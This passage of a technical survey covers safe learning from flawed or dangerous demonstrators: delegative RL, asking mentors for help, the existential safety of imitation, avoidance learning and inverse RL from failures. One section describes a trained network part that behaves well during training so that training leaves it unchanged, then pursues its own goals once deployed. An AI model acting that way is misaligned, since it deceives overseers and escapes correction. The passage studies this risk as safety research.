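An imitator aims only to match its demonstrator, but Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a learner that does nearly as well as possible even if its adviser is mediocre. The obstacle is traps, states that permanently reduce the reward an agent can get. Suppose one button gives a reward of 1 at every step and another ends all rewards forever. A learner that doesn't know which is which cannot find out safely by trying them.

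Kosoy's learner can delegate a step to an adviser and watch what it does. In every state, the adviser must never take an action that leads into a trap, and must take the best long-term action with at least some small probability ε. An adviser that picks the best action one time in 50 and otherwise wastes time harmlessly would qualify for an ε of 1%.

The learner starts with a finite list of hypotheses about both the world and the adviser. It picks one at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best plan under that hypothesis for a while. Before each action, it checks whether every hypothesis it still considers plausible gives the adviser some chance of taking that action. If so, it treats the action as safe and takes it; otherwise, it delegates to the adviser. The learner outperforms the adviser because it can routinely take actions that the adviser takes only rarely.

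Under this method, if the learner looks 16 times further ahead, the bound on its total regret grows by a factor of 8, so the bound on its average loss per step halves. The number of delegations roughly doubles. These results cover only worlds with finitely many states and actions.

Cohen asked Kosoy whether anything limits the learner's chance of entering a trap that the adviser enters with probability one in a billion. Kosoy confirmed that nothing does, because the paper assumes that the adviser's probability of an unsafe action is exactly zero. The learner checks only whether the adviser might take an action, not how likely that is, so even a one-in-a-billion action passes. If a mistaken hypothesis predicts a large reward beyond the trap, the learner may enter it deliberately. A confident imitator of the kind Cohen and colleagues designed would do so only about once in a billion tries.

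Kosoy added that the result extends easily to an adviser whose chance of an unsafe action is far smaller than ε, but the programmers must know both probabilities to get the best bound. Cohen preferred not to guess about traps, and noted that his α depends only on a guess about the true model's starting weight. Kosoy attributed the difference to the methods' goals, since near-optimal performance requires stronger assumptions than good imitation. The extension doesn't help with a demonstrator that often enters the lava, because its unsafe actions are not much rarer than its best ones.

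### Asking for help when mistakes are irreversible

Both methods must track a list of hypotheses, which is impractical in complex worlds. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces the list with a measure of how similar two situations are. It assumes that an action the mentor considers right in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Its agent follows an ordinary learning algorithm in familiar situations and asks the mentor in unfamiliar ones.

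Plaut and colleagues prove that similarity alone isn't enough. In the worst case, any agent whose rate of asking falls to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even when the mentor never would. Their construction divides the possible situations into many small sections, each with its own safe action. Asking about one section tells the agent nothing about the others, so it has to guess in most of them. But if the mentor's policy comes from a class simple enough to be learned in settings where mistakes are harmless, the agent's extra risk of catastrophe and its rate of asking both go to zero over longer runs.

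Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend this from avoiding catastrophe to earning a high reward in worlds that never reset. Their bound on the number of questions over T steps grows as

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)),

where n is the number of quantities needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constant factors, a million steps would require about 32,000 questions if one number described each situation and about 530,000 if it took ten. Many practical situations need far more than ten, so "self-sufficient" can mean asking about most decisions for a very long time.

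Plaut and colleagues measure regret against the mentor rather than the best policy, so they don't guarantee that the agent will be safer than the mentor. A mentor with a one-in-a-billion risk of catastrophe at each step has a 37% chance of surviving a billion steps, and an agent with the same chance of survival has zero regret. In the 2024 paper, they acknowledge that the guarantee becomes trivial when the mentor is sure to cause a catastrophe eventually, and suggest that it might be better to avoid applications where no mentor is almost always safe.

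Even an agent that reliably recognises unfamiliar situations and asks for help can get a harmful answer if its only teacher is a dangerous demonstrator. A human supervisor who did not provide the recordings could answer instead, but then the safety comes from the supervisor. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) considers an agent that has no mentor but can abstain from acting. Abstaining helps only where doing nothing is safe, as it is for a robot at the start cell but not for a car in the middle of a motorway.

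### Would an imitator of humans cause extinction?

Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that humans, though imperfect demonstrators, are safe in one important respect. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. An AI that took control and then let humanity die out would therefore be a very poor imitation of a human, so an advanced imitator probably wouldn't do this.

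Grilo (2024) posted an earlier version of the argument on a forum, where Matthew Barnett objected that nobody has taken control of humanity because nobody could, so history doesn't show what a person with that power would do. Grilo replied that most people stop wanting more resources at some point, and that hardly anyone would want extinction, since it would kill their own family and friends. Barnett thought that at least a tenth of people would take $10 trillion without others' consent if they could. He still expected imitators to be safe, but mainly because he doubted that they would become that powerful.

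Barnett's objection weakens the first premise much more than the second. We have no evidence about people with total control, but plenty that most people don't want everyone to die. An imitator with unusual powers might still become a tyrant, but that isn't the disaster Cohen and Hutter tried to rule out.

A separate objection is that training might produce something other than an imitator. Hubinger and colleagues (2019) described how a trained network could contain a part with its own goals, which behaves well during training so that training leaves it unchanged, then pursues those goals once the system is in use. Cohen and Hutter reply that such a part would have no reason to think about a world beyond its current computation. They also argue that its only useful job during training would be to approve the output of the part that predicts human behaviour. A fixed "yes" would do that job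 equally well, so further training should gradually remove the part with its own goals. Their argument is informal, and they hedge this last step because it depends on the network's design.

The argument also applies only to systems that do nothing but imitate. Developers often train an imitator further to earn reward, with a penalty for straying from its original behaviour. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show theoretically that this penalty may not keep the system close to the humans it learned from. When an imitator cannot confidently predict what a person would do in a strange situation, it gives some probability to many actions, and a reward-seeking system can exploit that uncertainty while incurring little penalty. The paper's proposed alternative builds on the cautious imitator that asks for help.

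Geoffrey Miller objected that some people want humanity, or at least a large part of it, to die, and that an imitator of those people would copy their aims. Grilo answered that such groups won't be able to afford the most powerful models, and that the leading models imitate people in general. This is somewhat reassuring about models trained from scratch, but fine-tuning an existing model on new demonstrators costs much less.

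In Miller's case, the premise about what the demonstrator would do with power is false. The premise that an advanced imitator copies well can still hold, but then a better copy of a harm-seeking demonstrator is better at causing harm. The argument also offers little assurance against smaller harms, even when the demonstrators are ordinary people. No human has ended humanity, but people run red lights every day, and an accurate imitator of many drivers would sometimes do the same.

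## Simulator experiments: keeping away from where the demonstrator goes

In avoidance learning, as Venuto and colleagues defined it in 2019, an agent uses recordings of a dangerous demonstrator to learn which places to stay away from. *On Avoidance Learning with Partial Observability* (2016) had already used the name for an agent that learns from its own accidents, without a demonstrator. When an action brings an aversive signal, the 2016 algorithm stops allowing that action in situations with the same features, then starts again. Venuto and colleagues wanted their agent to learn from someone else's accidents so that it would need fewer of its own.

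Their agent looks for the policy π that maximises

J(π) = E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] + β D(d_π ‖ d_e).

The first term is the agent's expected return, with discount factor γ. The second is the KL divergence of the agent's occupancy d_π from the demonstrator's occupancy d_e, weighted by β. Occupancy here covers states only.

### What the distance rewards

The map with three exits shows what the second term favours. The demonstrator never visits the goal or the pit. A share of zero for either would make the divergence infinite, so a practical estimate gives unvisited places a small share. The table shows the distance for four kinds of behaviour when the goal and the pit each get a share of 0.01 and when each gets 0.0001.

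| Learner's behaviour | Share of 0.01 | Share of 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| Walks into the lava | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
| Stays at the start | 1.12 | 1.10 |
| Walks to the goal | 1.18 | 2.70 |
| Walks to the pit | 1.18 | 2.70 |

The goal and the pit still score the same, because the distance rewards new places whether or not they are safe. The demonstrator began every walk at the start, but staying there scores almost as well with the larger share, because no demonstrator spends all its time there.

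The scores also have no natural scale. Each time the assumed share for unvisited places falls by a factor of ten, the score of a walk to the goal or the pit rises by about 0.77, without limit. The right β therefore depends on this assumed share, which the recordings cannot supply. Unlike *UNIQ*, SafeDICE, a method for fixed recordings, avoids the problem by minimising a distance.

On the map, adding the agent's own reward makes walking to the goal the best option for any positive β. If reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, walking there scores 1 + 1.18β in total, walking to the pit scores 1.18β, and staying put scores 1.12β.

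But this works only once the learner has found the goal. Until then it has no reward to guide it, and the distance measure gives it as much reason to try the pit as the goal. The reward may also not account for harm. Suppose a shortcut to the goal passes through something harmful that the demonstrator never touched. The learner gets at least as much reward for taking the shortcut as for taking the safe route, and the distance measure favours the shortcut because it is away from where the demonstrator went.

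The reply also depends on the demonstrator usually doing the wrong thing. The lapsing demonstrator reaches the goal in 999 walks out of 1,000 and enters the lava once. A learner that copies its usual walk scores almost 0 for distance from the demonstrator, while one that walks into the lava scores 2.30. If the reward for reaching the goal is 1, the lava is the better choice for any β above about 0.43. A learner should therefore keep its distance only from recordings that somebody has already sorted, or from a demonstrator that seeks the harm.

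### One number added to every action

To optimise the objective, Venuto and colleagues build on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. It relies on the advantage of each action, an estimate of how much better the action turned out than the policy's average from the same state. Their Algorithm 1 works as follows:

1. Estimate the demonstrator's occupancy from the recordings.
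2. Run the current policy and estimate its occupancy in the same way.
3. Estimate the advantage of every action the agent took.
4. Compute the KL divergence between the two occupancies, multiply it by β and add the result to every advantage.
5. Let PPO raise the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lower that of the others, within a limit on how far the policy may move. Then return to step 2.

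Step 4 is puzzling. It adds the same number to an action that led towards the lava and to one that led away from it. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, includes the short derivation that shows why such a constant has no effect on average. The probabilities of all actions in a state add up to 1, so for any constant c,

Σ ∇π(a|s) c = c ∇ Σ π(a|s) = c ∇1 = 0,

where the sums run over actions and ∇ is the direction in which the algorithm adjusts the policy. The pushes on the different actions cancel.

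Averaging over places loses the information about which exit to avoid. For example, take a learner that picks its exit at random, and give the goal and the pit, which the demonstrator never visits, a share of 0.01 each in the demonstrator's occupancy. The logarithm of the ratio of the learner's occupancy to the demonstrator's is then −1.08 in the lava, 2.41 at the goal and in the pit, and 0.02 at the start and in the hall. Used as a reward for each place, these numbers would steer the learner out of the lava. Their average, weighted by the time the learner spends in each place, is the KL divergence, 0.43. Algorithm 1 adds only this average, which favours no exit.

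The constant can still affect learning. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) studied algorithms that subtract a number, called a baseline, from every reward. Adding a positive constant is the same as lowering the baseline. They found that a low baseline makes a policy commit early to whatever it happened to try. When a learner had two actions, with rewards of 1 and 0, and a baseline of −1, between 5% and 22% of 100 runs settled on the action with reward 0, depending on the size of the learning steps. Their theory concerns natural policy gradient, a relative of PPO, so the size of the effect in PPO may differ.

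The KL divergence is never negative, so step 4 always pushes in this direction. If the learner's only walk in a batch ends in the lava and gets no reward, the walk's advantages may be close to 0. Adding the constant makes them positive, and the update then makes the lava exit more likely. Other batches cancel this effect on average, but a learner that has already committed to one exit may not collect those batches.

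Algorithm 1 as printed therefore can't steer the agent away from the demonstrator, except by accident. The experiments' code may have assigned a separate value to each state or each run, which would work. This matters for interpreting the results, because early commitment can speed up learning in an easy maze even if the agent isn't avoiding the demonstrator.

### A bonus for unfamiliar images

Counting visits to states becomes impractical when the agent sees the world through a camera, since one spot looks different from every angle. For such tasks, Venuto and colleagues train a neural network on the demonstrator's images to estimate how probable each image is. To judge a new image x, they compare its probability before and after one more round of training on x. The rise in its logarithm is the prediction gain PG, which is large for unfamiliar images. With negative gains set to zero, they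 turn it into a pseudocount,

N(x) = 1 / (exp(c PG(x) / √n) − 1),

where n is the number of training images and c is a constant. N stands for the number of times the demonstrator has, in effect, seen the image. The agent then receives a bonus of β/√N(x) at each step. With their best β of 0.1, an image with a pseudocount of 100 earns 0.01, and one with a pseudocount of 1 earns 0.1.

Because the bonus depends on the image, it can steer the agent in a way that the constant in Algorithm 1 can't. It resembles the bonuses other researchers use to encourage exploration, except that it counts the demonstrator's visits instead of the agent's, so it doesn't fade as the agent becomes familiar with a place. An agent could earn 0.1 per step by staring at a wall that the demonstrator had seen about once, and after ten steps it would have collected more than the maximum reward for reaching the goal. Reaching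 the goal also ends the episode, so the agent stops earning bonuses. The high success rates suggest that the agents didn't stall like this to collect bonuses in the three tasks tested, but Venuto and colleagues had tuned β on those tasks.

### Faster learning in the mazes

The first experiments used small two-dimensional grids in which the agent could turn left, turn right or move forward. The agent received a reward of between 0.1 and 1 for reaching the goal, with more for arriving sooner. Where a grid had several lava cells, Venuto and colleagues trained a separate lava-seeking demonstrator for each cell, and sampled 100 of the demonstrators' walks. They estimated occupancy either by averaging the walks or with a variational autoencoder (VAE), a neural network that learns to generate samples like its training data. They repeated each experiment with 20 random starting networks.

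The baselines were plain PPO and PPO-CVaR, a version that gives special weight to the worst outcomes. The table shows how many thousand frames of experience each method needed to reach 85% success.

| Grid | Avoidance, averaging | Avoidance, VAE | Plain PPO | PPO-CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThinHallwaysGrid | 37 | 26 | 27 | 26 |
| SuperFlowerGrid | 304 | 640 | 972 | 855 |
| SuperGrid | 106 | 162 | 178 | 169 |
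| LavaCrossingGrid-1 | 855 | 842 | 891 | 894 |
| LavaCrossingGrid-2 | 423 | 418 | 436 | 452 |
| LavaAvoidanceGrid | 48 | 68 | 70 | 65 |

Avoidance with simple averaging cut the experience needed by more than two thirds in SuperFlowerGrid, but in ThinHallwaysGrid it needed about a third more experience than plain PPO. The gains in the two lava-crossing grids were around 5% and could be noise, since the averages come without any measure of spread. Venuto and colleagues also chose the best weight for the KL term, which favours their method. The autoencoder made little difference overall. It did better than averaging in three grids and worse in the other three, despite needing fresh training at every update.

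The method did best where the lava was in a separate area, such as a room with a single entrance. This is presumably because the agent can then share the demonstrator's route up to the door without much loss, and everything beyond the door is worth avoiding. In some other grids, the agent had to follow the demonstrator for a while before turning off towards the goal.

None of these numbers measures safety. An agent with 85% success may enter lava in the other 15% of episodes or run out of time. Needing fewer frames probably means fewer accidents during training, but the table doesn't report them. The evidence on safety comes from maps of where the agents went. In one grid, the trained agent settled on a path one cell further from the lava than plain PPO did. Moves never go wrong in these grids, so both paths are equally safe, but the extra cell would matter for a robot that sometimes slips.

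The comparison with PPO-CVaR is also hard to interpret because that method learned a different version of the task, in which lava gave a reward of −1 and did not end the episode. PPO-CVaR therefore had an explicit penalty for harm, while avoidance learning had recordings of harm instead. The two methods did about equally well in ThinHallwaysGrid and LavaAvoidanceGrid when avoidance learning used the autoencoder.

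### Three-dimensional tasks

The gains were much larger in three environments that the agent saw through a simulated camera. In Sidewalk, the agent had to reach a red box without stepping into the road, and the demonstrator had learned to walk in or along the road, or to get stuck facing a wall. In FourRooms, the demonstrator went to a yellow box instead of the red one. In TMaze, it went down the hall without the goal. With the pseudocount bonus, agents succeeded more often, needed fewer frames and varied less from run to run. For some starting networks, plain PPO never learned the task.

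Venuto and colleagues urged caution about what they called an "incredible improvement". They stressed that the choice of random seeds matters, though they had picked their 20 at random. They also pointed out that the road fills the whole left side of the Sidewalk world and that entering it ends the episode. An agent that avoids the road is confined to a narrow strip that contains the goal, so it finds the goal sooner.

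The other two tasks are similar. In a T-shaped maze, one hall is right and the other is wrong, so a demonstrator that always picks the wrong one reveals the right one, and its recordings are as useful as an expert's. This tells us little about danger, since the wrong hall contains nothing harmful. But it does show that avoiding bad behaviour is informative only when there are few alternatives and most of them are good. On the map with the lava and the pit, ruling out one exit leaves an even chance of success or disaster.

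Sidewalk comes closest to a test of safety. Venuto and colleagues report that the agents with the bonus kept off the road there during training. In FourRooms, the agents with the bonus went to the wrong box less often.

### Rewarding dissimilarity from failures

One way to remove the incentive to go ever further from the recordings is to cap the reward for doing so. Wu and Cao (2025), in *On-Policy Reinforcement Learning From Failure via Sparse Reward Densification*, train a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish the agent's behaviour from a set of failures. Its output D runs from 0, for behaviour that looks like a failure, to 1. The agent's reward at each step includes a multiple of log D. Log D is −4.6 when D is 0.01 and −0.01 when D is 0.99, and it never exceeds 0, so an agent whose behaviour already looks nothing like a failure gains almost nothing by moving further away. This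 term still scores the goal and the pit equally, because neither appears among the failures used to train the discriminator.

The failures came from a policy that acted at random, and people with a basic understanding of the tasks judged them. This kind of demonstrator has no aims at all. Wu and Cao tested six simulated bodies and machines, with ten runs per method. The results for return were mixed:

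- On Humanoid, a simulated person learning to walk, their PPO version averaged 5,595, against 559 for plain PPO and 3,018 for the better of two methods that learn from expert demonstrations.
- On Walker2D, it averaged 4,944 against 3,123 for plain PPO.
- On HalfCheetah, plain PPO won by 1,697 to 1,350, and on HumanoidStandup by about 125,000 to 95,000.

A random policy makes a simulated person fall over almost immediately, so behaving differently from it often means staying upright, which is most of the task. Knowing how a random policy fails is less useful when there are many other ways to fail. Wu and Cao report no separate measure of harm, and they add that people may disagree about what counts as a failure.

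A follow-up paper, *Human-Inspired Multi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, White and colleagues, 2025), sorts the agent's attempts into classes by human rating. In its tennis example, missing the ball is a worse mistake than hitting it out. The method pushes the policy away from every class but the best, with a weight of 1 for the worst class and about half as much for each class above it. It scored higher than its predecessor in 22 of 24 comparisons across six simulated tasks. The largest gain, 226% for a four-legged robot with five rating classes, is doubtful. The reported average and error match those for another robot with four classes to the second decimal, which looks like a copying mistake. The printed update rule also subtracts the KL term where it should add it, so it would pull the policy towards the failures, the opposite of what the text describes.

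### Adding examples of success

Avoiding bad recordings is more useful when the learner also has good ones. In *Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad*, Hoang, Mai and Varakantham (2023) let an agent label its own runs as good if they earn enough reward within the cost limit, and as bad if they break the limit or earn too little. The agent then moves its occupancy towards the good runs and away from the bad. They prove that learning from bad runs alone need not improve the expected return, and in their experiments the agent couldn't learn a good policy without the good runs.

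In *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do* (Hoang, Mai and colleagues, 2025), the objective to minimise is

D(d ‖ G) − α D(d ‖ B),

where d, G and B are the occupancies of the learner, the good recordings and the bad ones. The paper proves that this objective is convex if α is at most 1, so an optimiser can't get stuck in a false minimum. Writing out the logarithms shows why. The only curved part is (1 − α) Σ d log d, which bends the right way as long as the push away from bad behaviour is no stronger than the pull towards good. At α = 1 the curved part vanishes, and the learner simply collects a reward of log(G/B) in each state.

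Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, add this log ratio as a bonus to the reward for finishing a task. They apply it to the state-action pair at each step and limit its size so that it can't overwhelm the task reward. Their formal definition gives the lowest possible bonus to any action the agent has never tried in either a successful or a failed run.

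The three rules give very different results on this map. Suppose the learner now also has a good recording of a walk from the start through the hall to the goal. The first column below repeats the log ratios for a learner that picks exits at random. The second compares the good recording with the bad one, giving every unvisited place a share of 0.01. The third applies Tsao and colleagues' definition to each exit, with the bonus capped at 1.

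| Place | Distance from the bad recording | Good recording against bad | Unseen counts as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start and hall | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Lava | −1.08 | −3.49 | −1 |
| Goal | 2.41 | 3.49 | 1 |
| Pit | 2.41 | 0 | −1 |

With a good recording, the start and the hall cancel out, so the learner has no reason to avoid them, and it prefers the goal to the pit. Treating unseen places as bad discourages the pit as strongly as the lava. This is cautious, but it would also discourage a better route that nobody has tried. Tsao and colleagues prove that in a world where actions always have the same effect, the best policy under their combined reward is also best for the original task. The proof relies on the fact that a move that once led to success can do so again.

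In practice, they estimate the ratio with a discriminator, which has to extrapolate to unseen actions. They used the method to improve robot policies that had already learned from demonstrations. On four simulated tasks, a large general-purpose robot policy needed about half as many steps to reach 90% success. On a real robot arm, the method exceeded 80% success at moving an object, opening a drawer and covering a knife with a cloth. Training on the task reward alone did not improve performance on the first two of these tasks.

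The discriminator normally contrasts successes with failures. In one test of what the failures contribute, Tsao and colleagues replaced some of them with more successes. The more real failures they kept, the faster a simulated arm learned to handle a can, so the failures contained information that the successes lacked. However, these were failures to complete the task, and the researchers did not measure harm.

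### Carrying avoidance to new places

Venuto and colleagues tested each agent in the same world where they had recorded the demonstrator, without moving the lava or trying a new street. Occupancy measured over grid cells could hardly transfer to a new layout, because it is tied to positions. If someone moved the lava to the other side of the map, the learner would keep avoiding the old spot. The image network might do better, since one road looks much like another, but it might also give a bonus for a strange-looking road because the demonstrator never saw it.

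Doan, Le and Ta (2025), in *Enhance Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Representation Learning*, come closer to a test of transfer in similar lava grids. They trained a network to turn each image into 50 numbers, so that states one step from lava ended up close together and far from safe states. After training on grids with one lava crossing, the network still separated the dangerous states from the safe ones in grids with two and three crossings. But this agent had no demonstrator, and it learned from labels that marked which states were unsafe. The labels may have made the difference, since a recording shows where someone went without identifying the danger.

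The comparison also shows that an agent can be too cautious. A stricter method corrected the agent's actions almost everywhere, even where no lava was near. That agent entered lava less often than any other, but it stayed near the start and earned no reward. Checking actions only near danger let the agent reach the goal, but it stepped into lava more often.

Quessy, Richardson and East (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision*, ran into the same problem with recordings of both kinds, some showing the goal being reached and others showing rules being broken on purpose. In one navigation task, agents with fewer than 125 demonstrations earned no reward. Their early attempts failed, each failure shrank the region they considered safe, and eventually they rarely left the starting position. When the researchers made the agent discard its recent attempts after a run of poor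 results, 25 demonstrations were enough.

People also generalise avoidance to harmless things that resemble dangerous ones. Norbury, Robbins and Seymour (2018), in *Value generalization in human avoidance learning*, showed volunteers flower-like shapes, some of which were usually followed by a painful shock or the loss of 10 cents. Pressing a button prevented this, but every five presses brought one extra shock or loss. A few shapes were harmless but closely resembled a dangerous one. The 26 people in the laboratory pressed the button for 22% of these lookalikes, and the 482 people online for 63%, perhaps because the online group found the shapes harder to tell apart.

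Confusion between shapes did not fully explain the pattern. In the model that fitted best, each outcome also changed the value of similar shapes, and the effect of bad outcomes spread much further than that of neutral ones. In the laboratory, the width of this spread on the model's scale was 0.75 for shocks and 0.03 for no shock. A learner that measures distance over grid cells has no such spread, because it treats the cell beside the lava as no more like lava than any other cell. Norbury and colleagues studied people learning from their own shocks, so their results don't show how far avoidance spreads after watching someone else get hurt.

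Among online participants, those who generalised more from losses also reported more anxiety and intrusive thoughts. The review *Measuring maladaptive avoidance* gives an example of this outside the laboratory, in which someone who has had a car accident may avoid the junction where it happened or stop driving altogether.

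## Simulator and robot experiments: learning a reward from successes and failures

An agent that simply avoids a failed attempt also discards the parts that were nearly right. If a person tries to flip a block onto its end and it topples over the other side, the next attempt needs a slightly gentler push, not a different movement. In *Imitation and Reinforcement Learning from Failed Demonstrations*, Grollman and Billard (2011) designed a robot controller to learn from such failures. They took inspiration from Andrew Meltzoff's 1995 finding that 18-month-old children can learn a task after watching only failed attempts at it.

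### Searching near a failed attempt

Grollman and Billard assume that the demonstrator is attempting the task and tries to correct each failure. If part of the movement is similar across several failed attempts, that part is probably right, so the robot copies it. Where the attempts differ, the demonstrator probably hasn't found the right movement yet, so the robot tries a new movement close to those attempts.

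For the uncertain parts, the robot uses a distribution of velocities with a dip at the demonstrated value, which they call a donut. Grollman and Billard (2012), in *Robot Learning from Failed Demonstrations*, construct it by doubling a wide bell curve and subtracting a narrow one with the same centre. At the strongest setting the two cancel at the centre, so the robot avoids the demonstrated velocity but favours velocities on either side of it. The strength of this effect is

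ε = 1 − 1/(1 + V),

where V measures how much the attempts vary. With no variation, ε is 0 and the robot copies the average attempt. If V is 9, ε is 0.9 and the robot explores widely.

Members of the laboratory guided a robot arm by hand through two failed attempts at each task. The robot then practised without any score, adding each new failure to its data, until it succeeded. It needed an average of 4.2 trials to flip a foam block onto its end and 6.7 to launch a ball into a basket. When each trial received a score, the robot needed about as many trials on the block as with an existing method called PoWER (4.3 against 4.6) and fewer on the basket (7.7 against 11.0). Its results also varied much less. But the basket averages come from only three sets of demonstrations.

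The approach worked poorly in harder problems. In simulated tasks with up to four settings to adjust at once, searching around the person's last attempt was the best strategy overall. With one person's failures, this took an average of 335 trials, while searching around all the attempts and avoiding each known failure took 6,547. The last attempt shows how far the person had got, whereas a few failures rule out very little of a large search space.

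A dangerous demonstrator can easily violate the method's assumptions. On the map with three exits, the demonstrator takes the lava exit in every recording, so the robot would treat that turn as correct and copy it. Even with a well-meaning demonstrator, the robot usually fails several times before it succeeds, and Grollman and Billard restrict the idea to failures that aren't catastrophic.

### Inverse reinforcement learning from failure

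Shiarlis and colleagues give the learner successes as well as failures. Many rewards fit the successes, and the failures help rule out some of them. The reward is a weighted sum of features, such as whether the robot is touching a person or has reached its target. Each feature has one weight learned from successes and another learned from failures, and the reward uses their sum. A feature count is the average number of times a feature occurs in a run.

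After counting the features in both sets of recordings, the algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Find a policy that earns a high reward under the current weights while otherwise acting as randomly as possible.
2. Count how often each feature occurs under this policy, from the starting positions of the successes and from those of the failures.
3. Move each success weight a small step, up if the feature occurs less often than in the successes and down if it occurs more often.
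4. Set each failure weight to (policy count − failed count) / λ.
5. Lower λ a little, unless it has reached a chosen minimum.

Suppose the current policy averages one collision with a person per run, and the failed runs average three. The difference is −2, so the failure weight is −0.2 if λ is 10 and −2 if λ is 1. The next policy will therefore collide with people less often. If the policy and the failed runs both reach the target once per run, the failure weight for reaching the target is 0. The learner can then imitate how the successful runs head for the target, even though the failed runs also did so.

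The algorithm lowers λ gradually because the failure weights jump to a new value in every round, while the success weights move in small steps. If λ is small from the start, a slight change in the policy can cause a large change in the reward, which changes the policy again, and the learner may oscillate. When λ is large, the failures have little effect, so the learner first learns the task from the successes. If λ starts at 10 and falls by 10% per round, it drops below 1 after 22 rounds.

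This schedule also reduces a problem that the method shares with avoidance learning. On the map, a learner that picks exits at random enters the lava, the goal and the pit a third of the time each, while the failed runs always enter the lava. With λ at 1, the failure weights are −0.67 for the lava and +0.33 for both the goal and the pit, so they reward the learner for entering the pit. The successful runs never enter the pit, so its success weight falls in every round, which gradually corrects the error. If the learner enters the pit in only one of a hundred runs by the time λ reaches 1, the mistaken bonus is 0.01.

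### What the failures added

The first tests used a simulated grid in which a robot had to reach a target while an obstacle moved around. Shiarlis and colleagues wrote one reward for the good demonstrator and another for the bad one, and scored each learned policy by both. A good policy scores high on the first and low on the second. Over 20 runs, they compared the method with standard inverse reinforcement learning from successes alone.

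| Test | Good demonstrator's aim | Bad demonstrator's aim | Effect of adding failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrasting | Reach the target, avoid the obstacle | Hit the obstacle | Higher good score, similar bad score |
| Overlapping | Reach the target, avoid the obstacle | Hit the obstacle and reach the target | Higher good score, but the learner still collected bad reward for reaching the target |
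| Complementary | Reach the target | Hit the obstacle | Higher good score, lower bad score |

The complementary test is the most relevant to safety. The good demonstrator was indifferent to the obstacle, so only the failures contained information about it. The learner used both the successes and the failures, and hit the obstacle less than the good demonstrator did. In the contrasting test, the successes already showed how to avoid the obstacle, and the failures mainly improved performance at the task. The failures still helped in this test when they covered only five starting positions and the successes covered 2,000.

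In a second simulation, an agent in a factory cleans, paints and joins two parts. The good demonstrator's largest reward was for joining them. The bad demonstrator had a heavy penalty for joining them but, like the good demonstrator, was rewarded for cleaning and painting the first part. Adding the failures to the training data brought the learner close to the good demonstrator's performance and lowered its score on the bad demonstrator's reward.

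In all these simulations, the failures came from demonstrators optimising a bad reward chosen by the researchers. These demonstrators were competent and consistent, and some of their aims were harmful. Shiarlis and colleagues motivate the method partly with the example of people learning to drive by trial and error, but these experiments don't test whether it works with failures caused by clumsiness or rare lapses.

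For the robot data, nobody knew the true reward behind the 47 expert runs, so Shiarlis and colleagues used the standard method to infer one reward from those runs and another from the 59 staged failures. They treated both as true and generated new demonstrations from them. Across six runs, adding the failures again improved the good score, but the bad score was about the same with or without them. Imitating the expert was apparently enough to keep the learner from behaving badly. Shiarlis and colleagues left running the learned policy on a robot to future work.

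Shiarlis and colleagues tested generalisation only by starting the learner from new positions in the same world, not in a different room or with a different kind of obstacle. The method might also handle those changes, since its navigation features describe the robot's position relative to the person and the target. In one example, the reward learned from both successes and failures was low all around the obstacle, whereas the reward learned from successes alone was flat there.

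### Graded demonstrators and videos

A label of success or failure doesn't show how bad a demonstrator was. Lee, Choi and Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Leveraged Gaussian Processes*, give each demonstrator a proficiency between −1 and +1. An expert has +1, and a demonstrator with −1 optimises the exact opposite of the expert's reward. The correlation between the rewards of two demonstrators with proficiencies a and b is

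cos(π|a − b| / 2).

The correlation is 1 between two experts and −1 between an expert and a fully negative demonstrator. A demonstrator with proficiency 0 has a correlation of 0 with the expert, so its recordings provide no information about the expert's reward.

In a simulated grid world, 160 recordings with 10% or 30% negative examples produced a better policy than 320 positive recordings, with an average loss of 0.12 compared with 0.17. When half of the 160 were negative, however, the loss was 0.23. With 640 recordings, the best mixture did no better than positive recordings alone. Lee and colleagues tested only proficiencies of +1 and −1, not the grades in between. A single proficiency score also can't separate a reckless driver's harmful habits from the driver's goal of reaching the destination.

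Learning from videos requires even less information about the demonstrator, because it needs no record of the demonstrator's actions. *Do's and Don'ts* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) used four videos of desirable behaviour and four of undesirable behaviour to guide agents that were learning a variety of movements without a set task. Such agents are rewarded for moving in new and distinct ways. A network trained on the videos estimates how likely each small movement is to come from a desirable video, and the method multiplies the agent's reward by this estimate, so a new movement earns almost no reward if it resembles those in the undesirable videos.

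In one test, Kim and colleagues declared the left side of the world hazardous and used videos of agents moving left as the bad examples. The trained agents explored the right side and avoided the left. A simple handwritten reward also worked very well, since the hazard was easy to describe. The handwritten reward did worse when the researchers wanted a simulated cheetah to run without rolling or flipping over. Running sometimes triggered the penalty for flipping, so the agent trained with that reward failed to learn to run properly. The agent trained with videos learned to run and avoided the unsafe movements.

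A simulated four-legged robot learned to run in every direction from videos that showed running in only a few. The bad examples were random movements. When Kim and colleagues removed the penalty for bad behaviour, the robot's running got worse at first and took a long time to recover. All the videos came from the same simulator the agent learned in, and Kim and colleagues note that such footage is hard to get for real robots.

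### Repairing a policy with its own failures

Sometimes the recordings contain no failures even though the demonstrator is unsafe. *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning* (Zhou and Li, 2017) simulated an expert on an eight-by-eight grid, where one move in five went in a random direction. The expert had a 24.6% chance of entering an unsafe area within 64 steps, yet all 10,000 recordings given to the learner showed the expert reaching the goal safely. Zhou and Li presumably selected these recordings, because an expert with that risk would enter an unsafe area in about 2,460 of 10,000 full-length runs.

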